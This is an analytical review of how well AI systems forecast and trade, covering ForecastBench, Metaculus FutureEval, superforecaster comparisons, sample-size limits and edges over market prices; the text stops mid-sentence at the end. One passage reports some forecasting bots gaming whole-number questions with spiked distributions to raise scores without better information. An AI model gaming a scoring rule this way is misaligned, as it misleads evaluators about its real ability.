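*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2017) studied 97 variables that published research had found to predict stock returns. It measured the return on a portfolio built from each variable during the original study's sample, between the end of that sample and publication, and after publication. Returns were 26% lower in the second period than in the first, and 58% lower in the third. A strategy that earned 10% a year in the original sample would earn about 7.4% between the end of the sample and publication, and 4.2% after publication.

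The first drop is an upper limit on how much of the original result came from searching the data until something worked. McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it. McLean told Fortune (2012) that these trades push prices closer to what companies are worth, which leaves less profit for later investors. The remaining returns were higher in stocks that are risky or hard to trade, where investors who copy the strategy have more trouble correcting prices.

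LLMs may be having a similar effect on news trading. *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) tested a strategy of buying stocks when GPT models rated their headlines as good and shorting them when the ratings were bad. The headlines covered 4,123 US companies and all came out after the models' training cutoff of September 2021. Before trading costs, the strategy's annual Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024.

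Lopez-Lira and Tang call this "suggestive evidence" that wider use of LLMs made prices more efficient. Their caution is reasonable. By the 1/√*T* formula, the first and last figures have standard errors of about 2.0 and 1.5, and a straight line fitted to all four falls by 1.8 a year, or roughly 2.2 standard errors. The decline is probably real, but the period also included a bear market and a recovery, and the models' knowledge of the world became more out of date every month.

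*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) isolated the effect of LLM adoption by simulating a market for a single asset and gradually replacing noise traders, who trade without useful information, with LLMs. Prices stayed closer to the asset's fair value as the share of LLMs rose, with all three model families. The families differed mainly in how aggressively they traded when they saw a mispricing. In a real market, nobody can look up a company's fair value, and LLMs that share a mistake could push prices away from it.

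Profits needn't disappear entirely as LLMs become widespread. Some predictability survives in Lopez-Lira and Tang's theoretical model, much as Grossman and Stiglitz argued that prices must leave some reward for research. But an LLM trader in 2026 probably faces better competitors than one in 2022 did, and many of them use LLMs too.

### Comparing models from different years

On most benchmarks, a constant score means no progress. In a market, it could mean that a model improved as fast as its opponents.

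Suppose a 2024 model earned an alpha of 5% in 2024, and its successor earns 5% in 2026. A leaderboard would show no improvement. If the evaluator also runs the old model in 2026 and it earns only 1%, the successor's alpha is 4 points higher in the same market. Without rerunning the old model, the evaluator can't tell whether the model improved while the market got harder or both stayed the same.

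However, the old model's alpha may also have fallen because the market regime no longer suits it or because its training data doesn't cover the past two years, so the drop isn't a reliable measure of how much the market has improved. Comparing the two models directly in 2026 is more useful, although the successor's more recent training data will account for part of its lead.

Alpha can't measure progress that all investors share. If every investor switched to the same better model, their average alpha before costs would still be zero, whereas a mathematics benchmark would show the improvement immediately. Forecasting tests such as ForecastBench have a milder version of this problem because their questions change over time, but they can still score forecasts against what happened.

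### Is adapting the ability worth testing?

A model can't have memorised a situation that has never occurred, so coping with new market conditions may be better evidence of reasoning than any exam. *AI-Trader* takes this view, arguing that robust agents must adjust their strategies to each market. Its example is MiniMax-M2, whose portfolio was about 1.5 times as volatile as the index in US shares but only half as volatile as the index in Chinese shares.

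Agents in live tests clearly react to market changes. During a technology rally in late August 2025, the 21 models in LiveTradeBench cut their average cash holdings from 17% to 7.5% within four trading days, and most of them raised their cash again after the market fell on October 10. But these reactions don't show that the models adapted well. The agents that sold during the 2020 crash also reacted, and a rule that sells whatever has fallen would have sold then too.

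In *AI-Trader*, DeepSeek V3.1 both succeeded and failed when acting on information it had read. Searching for news helped it avoid much of the fall in US shares on October 10. In China, it read a report of a "structural slow bull" market and moved into energy and bank stocks without checking the report against other sources. It then missed much of a rise that took the Shanghai index to a ten-year high on October 24. The model can appear to adapt well or badly depending on which episode is cited.

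A fairer test would compare each agent's return with what it would have earned by holding its average share in stocks throughout. The difference is the value of its timing. When Jia and colleagues compared their system's changing cash level with a constant one, the estimated returns were close, so changing it had added little.

Market regimes change rarely, which makes this question hard to answer with live tests. Suppose an agent predicts 70% of major turning points correctly, when guessing would get 50%. A test would need about 37 turning points for an 80% chance of a significant result, which would take more than 18 years if the market has two a year. Backtests can supply more turning points, but mostly from years that may be covered in the models' training data.

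## What do forecasting tournaments show?

The best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as top human forecasters, at least on the kinds of questions used in tournaments. As recently as spring 2025, the humans were clearly ahead. That change would have been very hard to see in trading contests, because an account balance depends on many things besides the forecasts.

### What a probability leaves out

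In a forecasting tournament, all entrants answer the same questions and are scored only on their probabilities. Suppose two models both forecast a 70% chance of a rate cut when a contract on the cut costs $0.60. One stakes 5% of its account on the contract and the other stakes half. If the central bank doesn't cut rates, the first model loses 5% of its account and the second loses 50%, but both get a Brier score of 0.49.

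A common deadline also removes most of the effect of timing. A trader who bought the contract a week earlier at $0.45 would make more from a cut than one who bought at $0.60. In a tournament that scores only final forecasts, both would get the same score if they ended at 70%. Entrants also can't do well by sitting out, as Grok 4.1 Fast did on Polymarket.

The resulting score is cleaner but narrower. It doesn't measure how well a model chooses how much to risk, when to wait, or which of a thousand contracts to focus on. Organisers choose the questions, most of which cover one event at a time. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Investors need answers to questions like that, and success on single-event questions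 may not carry over to conditional ones.

### How ForecastBench works

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). This claim depends heavily on how the benchmark compares forecasters who answered different questions.

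Each round has 500 questions. Half are "market questions" from the platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, although nobody bets money on Metaculus. Software generates the other half, the "dataset questions", by filling templates with data such as share prices from Yahoo! Finance, economic statistics and records of armed conflicts. For example, will a company's shares close higher on a certain date than they did today?

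The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like forecasting. LLMs have an advantage on dataset questions, which involve looking up a lot of data and working out how often something has happened before. Market questions more often require judgment about a one-off event.

Entrants join at different times, so some get easier questions than others, and ForecastBench adjusts for this. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data, explains how the main leaderboard does it. The difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. The adjusted score is the forecaster's squared error minus that difficulty, so lower scores are still better.

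Suppose the price implies 60%, a model forecasts 80%, and the event happens. The difficulty is 0.16 and the model's squared error is 0.04, so its adjusted score is −0.12. On another question, the price implies 30%, the model forecasts 40%, and the event happens. The difficulty is 0.49 and the model's squared error is 0.36, nine times as large as before, but its adjusted score is −0.13, so it gets about the same credit for both forecasts.

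Adjusting the scores seems to work reasonably well. In the institute's simulations, which Dominus reports, rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by the ordinary Brier score.

Entrants wait 50 days before they appear on the main leaderboard, so that enough of their questions can resolve. A preliminary leaderboard ranks them on dataset questions alone once at least 225 of those have resolved, usually after about ten days.

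### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

The top AI system in July came from Cassi AI. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, filters the results, and combines forecasts from several models. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the system was as accurate as the superforecasters' median forecast and got a *p*-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear by chance 41% of the time. The *p*-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

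In May, AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions. In July, Cassi's system became the first AI to rank above them on market questions. On the preliminary leaderboard, 17 submissions were ahead of the superforecasters, up from one shortly before.

But a high *p*-value doesn't show that two forecasters are equal, because a small test would also produce one if they were quite different. Dominus gives figures for market questions that allow a rough check. The average adjusted score was −0.0220 for Cassi's system, with a 95% interval from −0.0403 to −0.0055, and −0.0173 for the superforecasters, with an interval from −0.0354 to −0.0016. (Whether either one really beats the market price is a separate question.)

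The difference between them is 0.0047, with a standard error of about 0.012. The true difference would have to be about 0.03 for the test to have an 80% chance of a significant result, and that is more than a third of the superforecasters' Brier score on those questions, 0.083. One of the two could therefore be considerably better than the other without the test detecting it.

Much of this uncertainty comes from the human forecasts. Thirty-nine superforecasters made one set of forecasts on July 21, 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The overall score is a plain average of the market and dataset scores, so those 57 questions together count as much as the 521 resolved dataset questions.

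It also means the 17 submissions are not independent evidence, because they are all compared with the same human score. If the superforecasters were unlucky in July 2024, every AI system looks better as a result.

### The objections to the comparison

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems have kept improving while the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the problem too. It cautions that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, that results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the evidence is more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

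The age of the forecasts could bias the comparison if superforecasters have improved since 2024 or the difficulty adjustment is imperfect. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis, so a superforecaster today may well be more accurate than the same person was two years ago. The error could also go in the other direction, because if market prices have become more accurate since 2024, today's AI systems have a harder standard to beat than the superforecasters did.

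Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, when discussion and updating are essential to how they normally work. It cites earlier research in which teams consistently did better than individuals. The objection seems fair against the claim that AI has matched the best that humans can do, but less relevant to whether AI has matched individual superforecasters.

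The comparison arguably understates how well AI does against individual forecasters. A reader of an earlier announcement by the Forecasting Research Institute pointed out that it compared a single LLM with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than most of the crowd's members. This criticism applies less to Cassi's system, which is itself a small crowd of models.

The two kinds of question also overlap. Good Judgment quotes the market question "Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record?", which a forecaster can largely answer from climate data. If many market questions are like this, a lead on market questions is weaker evidence of judgment about new situations.

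New human forecasts would settle some of this. The institute planned another superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to be public as of early December. Good Judgment expects another one-off round to go out of date in the same way, and would prefer a continuous contest in which people and AI systems keep updating their forecasts.

### How the superforecasters' score fell by itself

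ForecastBench publishes its scores as a Brier Index. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the institute introduced this index in March 2026 to make scores easier to communicate. Always answering 50% gives an index of 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%.

In April, the superforecasters had an index of 80.3 on market questions. By August, it was 75.6. They had made no new forecasts in the meantime, and their adjusted score had hardly changed. Dominus traced the fall to the formula:

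index = 100 × (1 − √(*C* + *a*)).

Here *a* is the forecaster's adjusted score and *C* is the average difficulty of all the resolved market questions. Adding *C* to *a* gives roughly the ordinary Brier score the forecaster might have got on a typical set of questions. But *C* changes whenever more questions resolve, and it rose by about 37% over these four months because the market's forecasts were further from the outcomes on the newer questions.

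| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average difficulty, *C* | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Superforecasters' adjusted score, *a* | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| *C* + *a* | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

The change doesn't affect rankings on any one day, since everyone's index uses the same *C*. Cassi's system had an index of 76.6 in August, one point ahead of the superforecasters. With April's value of *C*, its index would have been about 81.5, and it would still have been ahead.

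Index scores from different dates are not directly comparable, though. The best AI system in April had an index of 75.8, but if its adjusted score stayed the same, its index would have fallen to about 71.8 by August, when the superforecasters had 75.6. Comparing its April index with their August index would wrongly suggest that it was already as good as they were.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

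Metaculus's FutureEval recruits human forecasters every season, which avoids the problem of relying on old human forecasts. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 AI bots answered 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions.

The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had only the last hour and a half, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. To compare the bots with the professionals, Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on the other 198 questions, because picking them on the shared questions would have favoured bots that were lucky there. Metaculus then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

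FutureEval ranks individual entrants by peer score, which measures how much better a forecaster did than the other entrants on the same question. Scores on each question average zero. Peer scores adjust for a question's difficulty without a market price, but they also depend on how strong the other entrants are, so 15 points against weak bots indicates less skill than 15 points against professionals.

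Comparing just the two teams gives a head-to-head score. For an event that happens, it is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

If the bots forecast 80%, the professionals forecast 60% and the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about 29. If it doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities of "no", and the bots score 100 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about −69. Like the Brier score, this rule rewards honest forecasts, but it punishes confident mistakes much more. If the bots put 99% on an event that the professionals put at 80%, and it doesn't happen, the bots score about −300, which would lower their average over 99 questions by about three points.

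The table shows the bot team's average score in each season. The last row comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval is estimated from the reported *p*-value of 0.935.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
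| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | About −6.6 to 6.1 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. In summer 2026, the difference was about 0.3%.

The first four seasons show no clear trend, and Metaculus notes that the bots' true score could have been about −15 in all of them. The jump between spring 2025 and spring 2026 is about four standard errors, which is much too large to be luck. Good Judgment's reply in July 2026 still said that Metaculus's professionals led "by a large margin", which was true of most of the earlier seasons but not of the latest one.

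The small change from spring to summer 2026 could easily be noise. Combining the two seasons gives an average of about −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1. So the professionals may still have a modest lead, but a gap like the one in 2024 looks very unlikely.

Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. In spring, they would have taken nine of the top ten places on a joint leaderboard. In summer, according to Wilson, they took the top four places and six of the top ten. Bots do better when their forecasts are combined, but only with those of other good bots. In summer, the combined forecasts of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals.

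The professionals also did better than the bots on 64% of the questions in spring, but the overall result was nearly a tie because the bots won by larger margins. Counting wins can be misleading here because it favours overconfidence. If an event has a 95% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 99% will beat one who says 95% in 95 cases out of 100, but will score about four points worse on average because the rare losses are so large.

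Some details of the scoring help the bots. Metaculus reports that its software rejects the worst numerical forecasts, so bots aren't penalized for them. Some bots also exploited questions with whole-number answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month. They submitted a distribution with a spike at every whole number and nothing in between, which raised their scores even though their forecasts were no better informed. People couldn't do the same because they have to draw their distributions by hand. Metaculus changed the format of such questions when it found them.

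### How much can fifty questions show?

The Metaculus Cup ranks people and AI systems on one leaderboard. An AI system won the cup for the first time in summer 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In the previous cup, people came first and second, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third.

The cup has only about fifty questions a season, and Alexander's earlier post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) warns that every such competition involves a lot of luck. In FutureEval's spring results, a typical entrant's average peer score over 99 questions had a 95% interval of about ±7 points. Over 50 questions, the interval would be about ±10 points, a standard error of about 5.

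Two entrants who answer the same questions share some of their luck. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference between them is also about 5 points. The true gap between them would have to be about 12 points per question for the cup to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In FutureEval's joint leaderboard for spring, only 11 points separated first place from 20th. The cup's questions and entrants are different, so the comparison is rough, but fifty questions are too few to rank the best forecasters.

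de Neufville shows the standings on August 20, with the cup still running. An AI system called laertes led with 661 points, two people were next with 621 and 588, and the bots cassi and manticAI followed with 557 and 533. Spread over fifty questions, the lead was less than one point per question, and the gap between first and fifth was under three.

The number of AI systems near the top is better evidence than who won. On August 20, AI systems held five of the top ten places. But de Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that AI systems are as good as human forecasters.

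### Are rankings more stable than in trading contests?

Rankings in forecasting tournaments seem to be fairly stable. Dominus reports an analysis by the institute in which ForecastBench rankings on market questions reach a correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9 after 50 days, and about 70% of the entrants in the top quarter stay there. The evidence from trading is mixed. Wang's rankings changed a lot from year to year, while those in *AI-Trader* carried over fairly well between markets, but each test had only six models.

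The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of forecasting tournaments over trading contests. ForecastBench has tested more than 500 forecasters, including old and weak models that are easy to rank consistently below strong ones. Trading contests usually involve a handful of leading models, which are harder to separate. When Metaculus looked only at its ten best bots in spring, it couldn't separate them either. Their average peer scores ran from 13.2 to 18.9, and each had an interval about 8.5 points wide.

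However, some entrants do well in one tournament after another. In FutureEval's spring tournament, manticAI came fourth of 173 bots and cassi came sixth, and in August both were in the top five of the Metaculus Cup. A system from Cassi AI also led the AI entrants on ForecastBench. Preseen's two bots came second and fifth in FutureEval's spring tournament, around the time its system came third in the spring cup. FutureEval shares some questions with Metaculus's main site, so these results aren't fully independent, but they are unlikely to all be luck. In the trading contests, by contrast, Qwen3 Max's win in Alpha Arena didn't carry over to *AI-Trader*.

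Repeated success reflects the performance of the whole system, though. Cassi could keep doing well because of how it searches and combines forecasts, even if it changed its underlying models.

### The model or the harness?

Metaculus runs its own bots to separate the two. In spring 2026, it entered 65 that shared a short prompt but mostly used different LLMs. Each bot searched for news, made five forecasts and combined them. GPT-5.1, set to reason for longer before answering, scored highest at 11.3, with a 95% interval from 7.2 to 15.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and o3 followed with scores between 8 and 9, too close to the leader for a clear ranking.

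The amount of reasoning made a more consistent difference. At its standard setting, GPT-5.1 scored only 4.6. Metaculus compared eight pairs of versions that differed in how long they reasoned, and the longer-reasoning version did better in every pair. If reasoning made no difference and the pairs were independent, that would happen about once in 256 tries, but all the pairs answered the same questions and so shared some luck. LiveTradeBench showed no such advantage, probably because its returns were too noisy.

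Changing the news source had less effect. Eleven bots used DeepSeek-R1 with different search setups, and Metaculus found that noise could explain the differences in their scores. Bots that differ only in their search engine should therefore score fairly similarly, at least with that model.

The rest of the harness seems to matter more than it used to. A bot with Metaculus's simple prompt won the tournament in early 2025, and another came second of 96 that spring. The best bot with that prompt came 14th of 134 in autumn 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus attributes this decline to better harnesses. After the autumn tournament, it surveyed 39 developers and concluded that harness choices matter much more once everyone uses a leading model.

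But the winners in spring had newer models as well as better harnesses. The ten best outside bots whose developers answered that season's survey all used GPT-5.2 or later, and nine used GPT-5.4. None of Metaculus's twelve best simple bots used GPT-5.4. Outside developers could switch models during the season, while Metaculus kept its own bots the same. Using GPT-5.4 was also the strongest single predictor of a bot's score in the survey, though it was not statistically significant. So the simple bots may have fallen behind partly because their models were older.

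Alexander estimated in November 2026 that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. If that is right, a good harness improves forecasts about as much as half a year of progress in the underlying models. A direct test would use four bots, pairing the winning harness and the simple prompt with both an old model and a new one, on the same questions. It would also show whether a better harness helps a strong model more than a weak one.

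## Can AI forecasters beat the market price?

Most AI forecasters do worse than the market price, though a few of the newest may do slightly better. This is hard to settle because a system that knows the price can score well by repeating it, and confirming a small improvement can take thousands of questions.

### What copying the price would score

ForecastBench puts a market price in the prompt for every market question. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 had the best score of the models that the Forecasting Research Institute tested. Its forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prices in its prompts. This suggests that the model copied the prices but doesn't prove it, because about half of the market questions have a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, and any sensible forecaster would agree with most of those prices.

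Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying the market price. The table compares that score with other results on market questions in August 2026, using ForecastBench's Brier Index, on which higher is better.

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
| --- | --- |
| Always answering 50% | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
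| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts are due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The two copying scores differ because the price in the prompt is ten days old by the time forecasts are due. Over 3,175 questions, the older price had a Brier score of 0.084 and the newer one 0.077.

The baseline models answered the same questions with and without the market price. Seeing the price improved their scores in 29 of 30 runs, typically by about 16 points, but they would have done better by submitting it unchanged, because their adjustments reduced accuracy on average. Without the price, they scored 51.5. These models lack the tools and harnesses that competing systems use, so that score doesn't show that LLMs can't forecast.

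The superforecasters also had the market price, and some relied on it. One wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right." Their score and Cassi's are therefore best judged by how far they exceed 70.9, which is 4.7 points for the superforecasters and 5.7 for Cassi.

### 527 forecasters against the price

Dominus also tested whether luck could explain each forecaster's lead or deficit, using all 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. Each entry was measured by its average edge over the price, which is ForecastBench's adjusted score with the sign reversed so that higher is better.

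With 527 tests, some entries will look good by chance, so Dominus applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none were significantly better. Two had looked better before the correction. That is about the number expected by chance if there was no real edge among the 90 entries whose results were compatible with no edge or a positive one.

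The figure of 442 somewhat overstates how many forecasters did worse than the price they saw. The test compared forecasts with a newer price than the one in the prompt, so a forecaster that exactly copied the prompt's price would have an expected edge of −0.0076. On the published leaderboard, 88% of entries scored no better than copying the newer price would, and 75% scored no better than copying the older price in the prompt.

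Although no entry survived the correction, some system may still be able to beat the price. To survive on its own, an entry would need a *p*-value below about 0.0001. If its results were as uncertain as Cassi's, its true Brier score would have to be about 0.04 better than the price's for it to have an 80% chance of reaching that threshold. This is more than half of the price's Brier score, so the test could easily miss a useful edge.

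The two entries that looked better were Cassi's system, with an edge of 0.0220 (*p* = 0.004), and the superforecasters, with 0.0173 (*p* = 0.017). Dominus reports these *p*-values without the correction, on the grounds that the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out Cassi, and Good Judgment had singled out the superforecasters, three weeks earlier. A researcher who tests two forecasters chosen in advance doesn't have to correct for the other 525.

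The argument works well for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is weaker for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for leading the AI entrants on this same leaderboard, and that lead must have been based on many of the same questions. If 90 independent forecasters had no edge, the best would have a *p*-value of 0.004 or lower about 30% of the time. The real entries overlap, so the chance is probably below 30%, but Cassi's result is still less impressive than 0.004 suggests.

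Dominus lists nine limitations in all. Outside teams don't publish their prompts, so a forecast close to the price doesn't reveal how the system arrived at it. For the anonymous entry red-lizard, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price, but that threshold is arbitrary, and a wider one would give much higher percentages. Only ForecastBench's own models were compared with and without the price. The copying scores are based on the assumption that the set of questions is representative, and they change as more questions resolve. Copying the newer price would have scored 76.3 in April.

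Forecasters did best against the price when the market was unsure. Their average edge was 0.035 higher on the most uncertain questions than on the nearly settled ones, a gap about twice the superforecasters' lead. *TimeSeek* (2026) found the same pattern in a separate test, where models competed best with prices near 50% and worst when the market had a strong consensus. A benchmark full of nearly settled questions may therefore make forecasters look worse against the price than one with more open questions. The mix of questions doesn't explain the superforecasters' lead, though, because their edge barely changed when Dominus adjusted for it, from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

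### How many questions does it take?

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov score forecasters in Foresight Arena by the same edge over the price. They call this edge the Alpha Score, which is unrelated to a portfolio's alpha. They also derive how many questions a test needs.

Let *b* be the market price, *p* the forecast and *x* the outcome (1 or 0). The edge on one question is

(*b* − *x*)² − (*p* − *x*)² = *b*² − *p*² − 2*x*(*b* − *p*).

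The outcome is the only random part. If the event's true probability is *q*, the variance of *x* is *q*(1 − *q*). The formula multiplies *x* by 2(*b* − *p*), which multiplies the variance by the square of that, so the variance of the edge is

4*q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *p*)².

For a forecaster who copies the price, *b* − *p* is zero, so the edge is exactly zero on every question, with no noise.

Over *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average edge is the square root of this variance divided by *n*. As with the Sharpe ratio, an 80% chance of passing a 5% test requires a true edge of 2.49 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

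*n* = 6.2 × 4*q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *p*)² / edge².

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume events with even odds and forecasts that differ from the price by 0.15. The formula then becomes *n* = 0.139 / edge².

| True edge | Questions needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

The edge depends heavily on the assumed gap of 0.15. If a forecaster's probabilities are exactly right and differ from the price by *d*, the formula for the expected Brier score gives an average edge of *d*² over the price, which is 0.0225 at a gap of 0.15. A forecaster with an edge of 0.02 is therefore almost perfect, while one with an edge of 0.01 is partly mistaken in its disagreements with the price.

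Putting *d*² into the formula gives, at even odds,

*n* = 6.2 / *d*².

| Gap between the price and the true probability | Edge | Questions needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 0.0225 | 275 |
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 620 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 2,500 |
| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 15,500 |

If a market is typically off by 5 points, even a forecaster who knows every true probability needs about 2,500 questions to demonstrate an edge. Fewer questions are enough when events are nearly certain, because their outcomes vary less. For events with a 95% chance, the forecaster needs about 470 questions to demonstrate an edge with the same 5-point gap.

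Nechepurenko and Shuvalov write at one point that the standard error shrinks as an agent's forecast moves further from the price, but their own formula implies that it grows. Bold forecasts help a test because doubling the gap between forecast and price only doubles the noise, while it quadruples the agent's edge if the forecast is right, or its loss if the price is right.

An agent's edge over the market price can come from better calibration or better resolution. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Resolution is how well its forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Prices in busy markets are usually close to calibrated, so most of an agent's edge has to come from better resolution, which requires information or insight that the price doesn't reflect.

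The leaderboard in their paper comes from a simulation, and its model names are placeholders. A note in the results section explains this, but the introduction describes the results as a live evaluation over 50 rounds. The leaderboard puts claude-opus-4-5 ahead of the market by 0.0049 and glm-4-7 behind by 0.0077, but these scores do not measure the performance of Claude or GLM. They do illustrate the sample-size problem, because none of the three simulated agents with a positive score had a statistically significant lead after about 350 questions.

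### When questions share an outcome

The formulas assume independent questions, but prediction markets often sell many contracts on one event. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, describe seven contracts on rainfall in Dallas in January 2026, each of which paid out if the total passed a different threshold. If a model forecasts a drier month than the market prices imply, it will give lower probabilities than the market on most of the seven, and one storm can make all those forecasts look bad.

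Suppose a test uses groups of *m* related questions, and the edges within a group have a correlation of ρ. The number of independent questions that would give the same precision is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

If questions come in groups of seven with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, 350 questions provide only as much information as about 88 independent ones. The test would need 1,400 questions, or 200 groups, to provide as much information as 350 independent questions.

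Questions about the same event can be correlated, which makes a large dataset worth fewer independent questions than it contains. Prophet Arena's 72,136 questions came from 1,367 events, or about 53 per event. With a correlation of 0.1 within each event, they would be worth about 11,700 independent questions, and with a correlation of 0.5, about 2,700. These figures would be lower still if some events had more questions than others.

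Evaluators can allow for this by resampling whole events instead of single questions when they calculate an interval. Gu and colleagues did so, but Dominus resampled questions one at a time, which could make the *p*-values for Cassi and the superforecasters too small. Resampling events doesn't fully solve the problem, because a surprise from the central bank can decide contracts on interest rates, share prices and a recession, which a dataset would list as separate events.

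One advantage of related contracts is that their prices can expose a mistake. In the Dallas market, prices implied a higher chance of more than 3 inches of rain than of more than 2 inches, which is impossible. Gemini 3 detected this, gave less weight to the prices, and put the chance of more than 2 inches at 22%, when a contract on that outcome cost $0.98. The total stayed below 2 inches. Few people may have been trading at those prices, so the market was probably not hard to beat.

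### Would matching the price be enough?

A model that matched the market's accuracy without seeing the price would already be a strong forecaster. According to a paper described by Fortune (2026), Kalshi's forecasts of US inflation and unemployment had almost the same errors as the Bloomberg consensus, which combines economists' forecasts. A model that matched Kalshi using only news and data would therefore forecast about as well as those economists combined. It would have no advantage over the market to trade on, but a test of reasoning doesn't have to require one.

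It is hard to make sure that a model with web access hasn't looked up the market price. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. In explaining one forecast, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers." The backtest began with the November 2024 decision and can have covered no more than about 14 meetings, too few to detect a modest advantage for either the system or the market.

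*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared forecasts from four web-enabled agents with betting odds on all 104 matches. The odds had a Brier score of 0.469, and the best agent scored 0.471. (These scores are higher than those for yes-or-no questions, presumably because they add up the errors for a win, a draw and a loss.) The difference is far too small to matter over 104 matches. The paper concludes that the agents recovered the market's information without exceeding it, but an agent can recover that information either by analysing the teams or by looking up the odds. Gemini rarely cited the market, and its forecasts differed most from the odds.

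Averaging the model's forecast with the price is one way to tell independent reasoning from copying. In the earlier rate-cut example, with a true chance of 70%, the price at 60% and the model at 80% are equally accurate, but their average is exactly right and has an edge of 0.01. If the model had copied the price, the average would simply equal the price. If the average beats the price over many questions, the model's forecasts must contain some information that the price lacks, even if they score no better than the price on their own.

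Models and markets seem to make different mistakes. In *TimeSeek*, the correlation between the size of a model's errors and the size of the market's was only 0.19 to 0.41, depending on the model. But a weak model also makes different mistakes from the market, so the differences are useful only if averaging the model's forecast with the market price is more accurate than using the price alone.

### Evidence from newer models

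The best recent evidence that LLMs can beat the price comes from Gu and colleagues. They collected 94,453 forecasts from 18 combinations of recent model and prompt, and compared each forecast with the Kalshi or Polymarket price at the time. Five combinations beat the price by 0.003 to 0.008 on a Brier-type score, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. Two of the five used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the other three used Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Eleven of the remaining combinations did significantly worse than the price.

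If none of the 18 models had an edge, fewer than one would be expected to do this well by chance. However, the same lucky outcomes may have helped many of them, and Gu and colleagues didn't correct for multiple tests. Based on their published intervals, only one version of Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably survive the correction that Dominus used. One of the researchers also works for Kalshi, which benefits from interest in AI trading.

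The forecasting setup includes market data in the prompt, so these models probably improved on the price rather than matching it independently. Staying close to the price also reduces noise, which makes a small edge easier to detect. The older Gemini 3, for example, was within 5 percentage points of the price on 81% of its forecasts.

### Profit without better forecasts

Gu and colleagues also explain why accuracy and profit don't always go together. They study a rule that makes larger bets when the model disagrees more with the market. For a yes-or-no question, the model buys 2(*p* − *b*) contracts at the price *b*, or bets against the event if *p* is lower than *b*. Ignoring trading costs, its profit is

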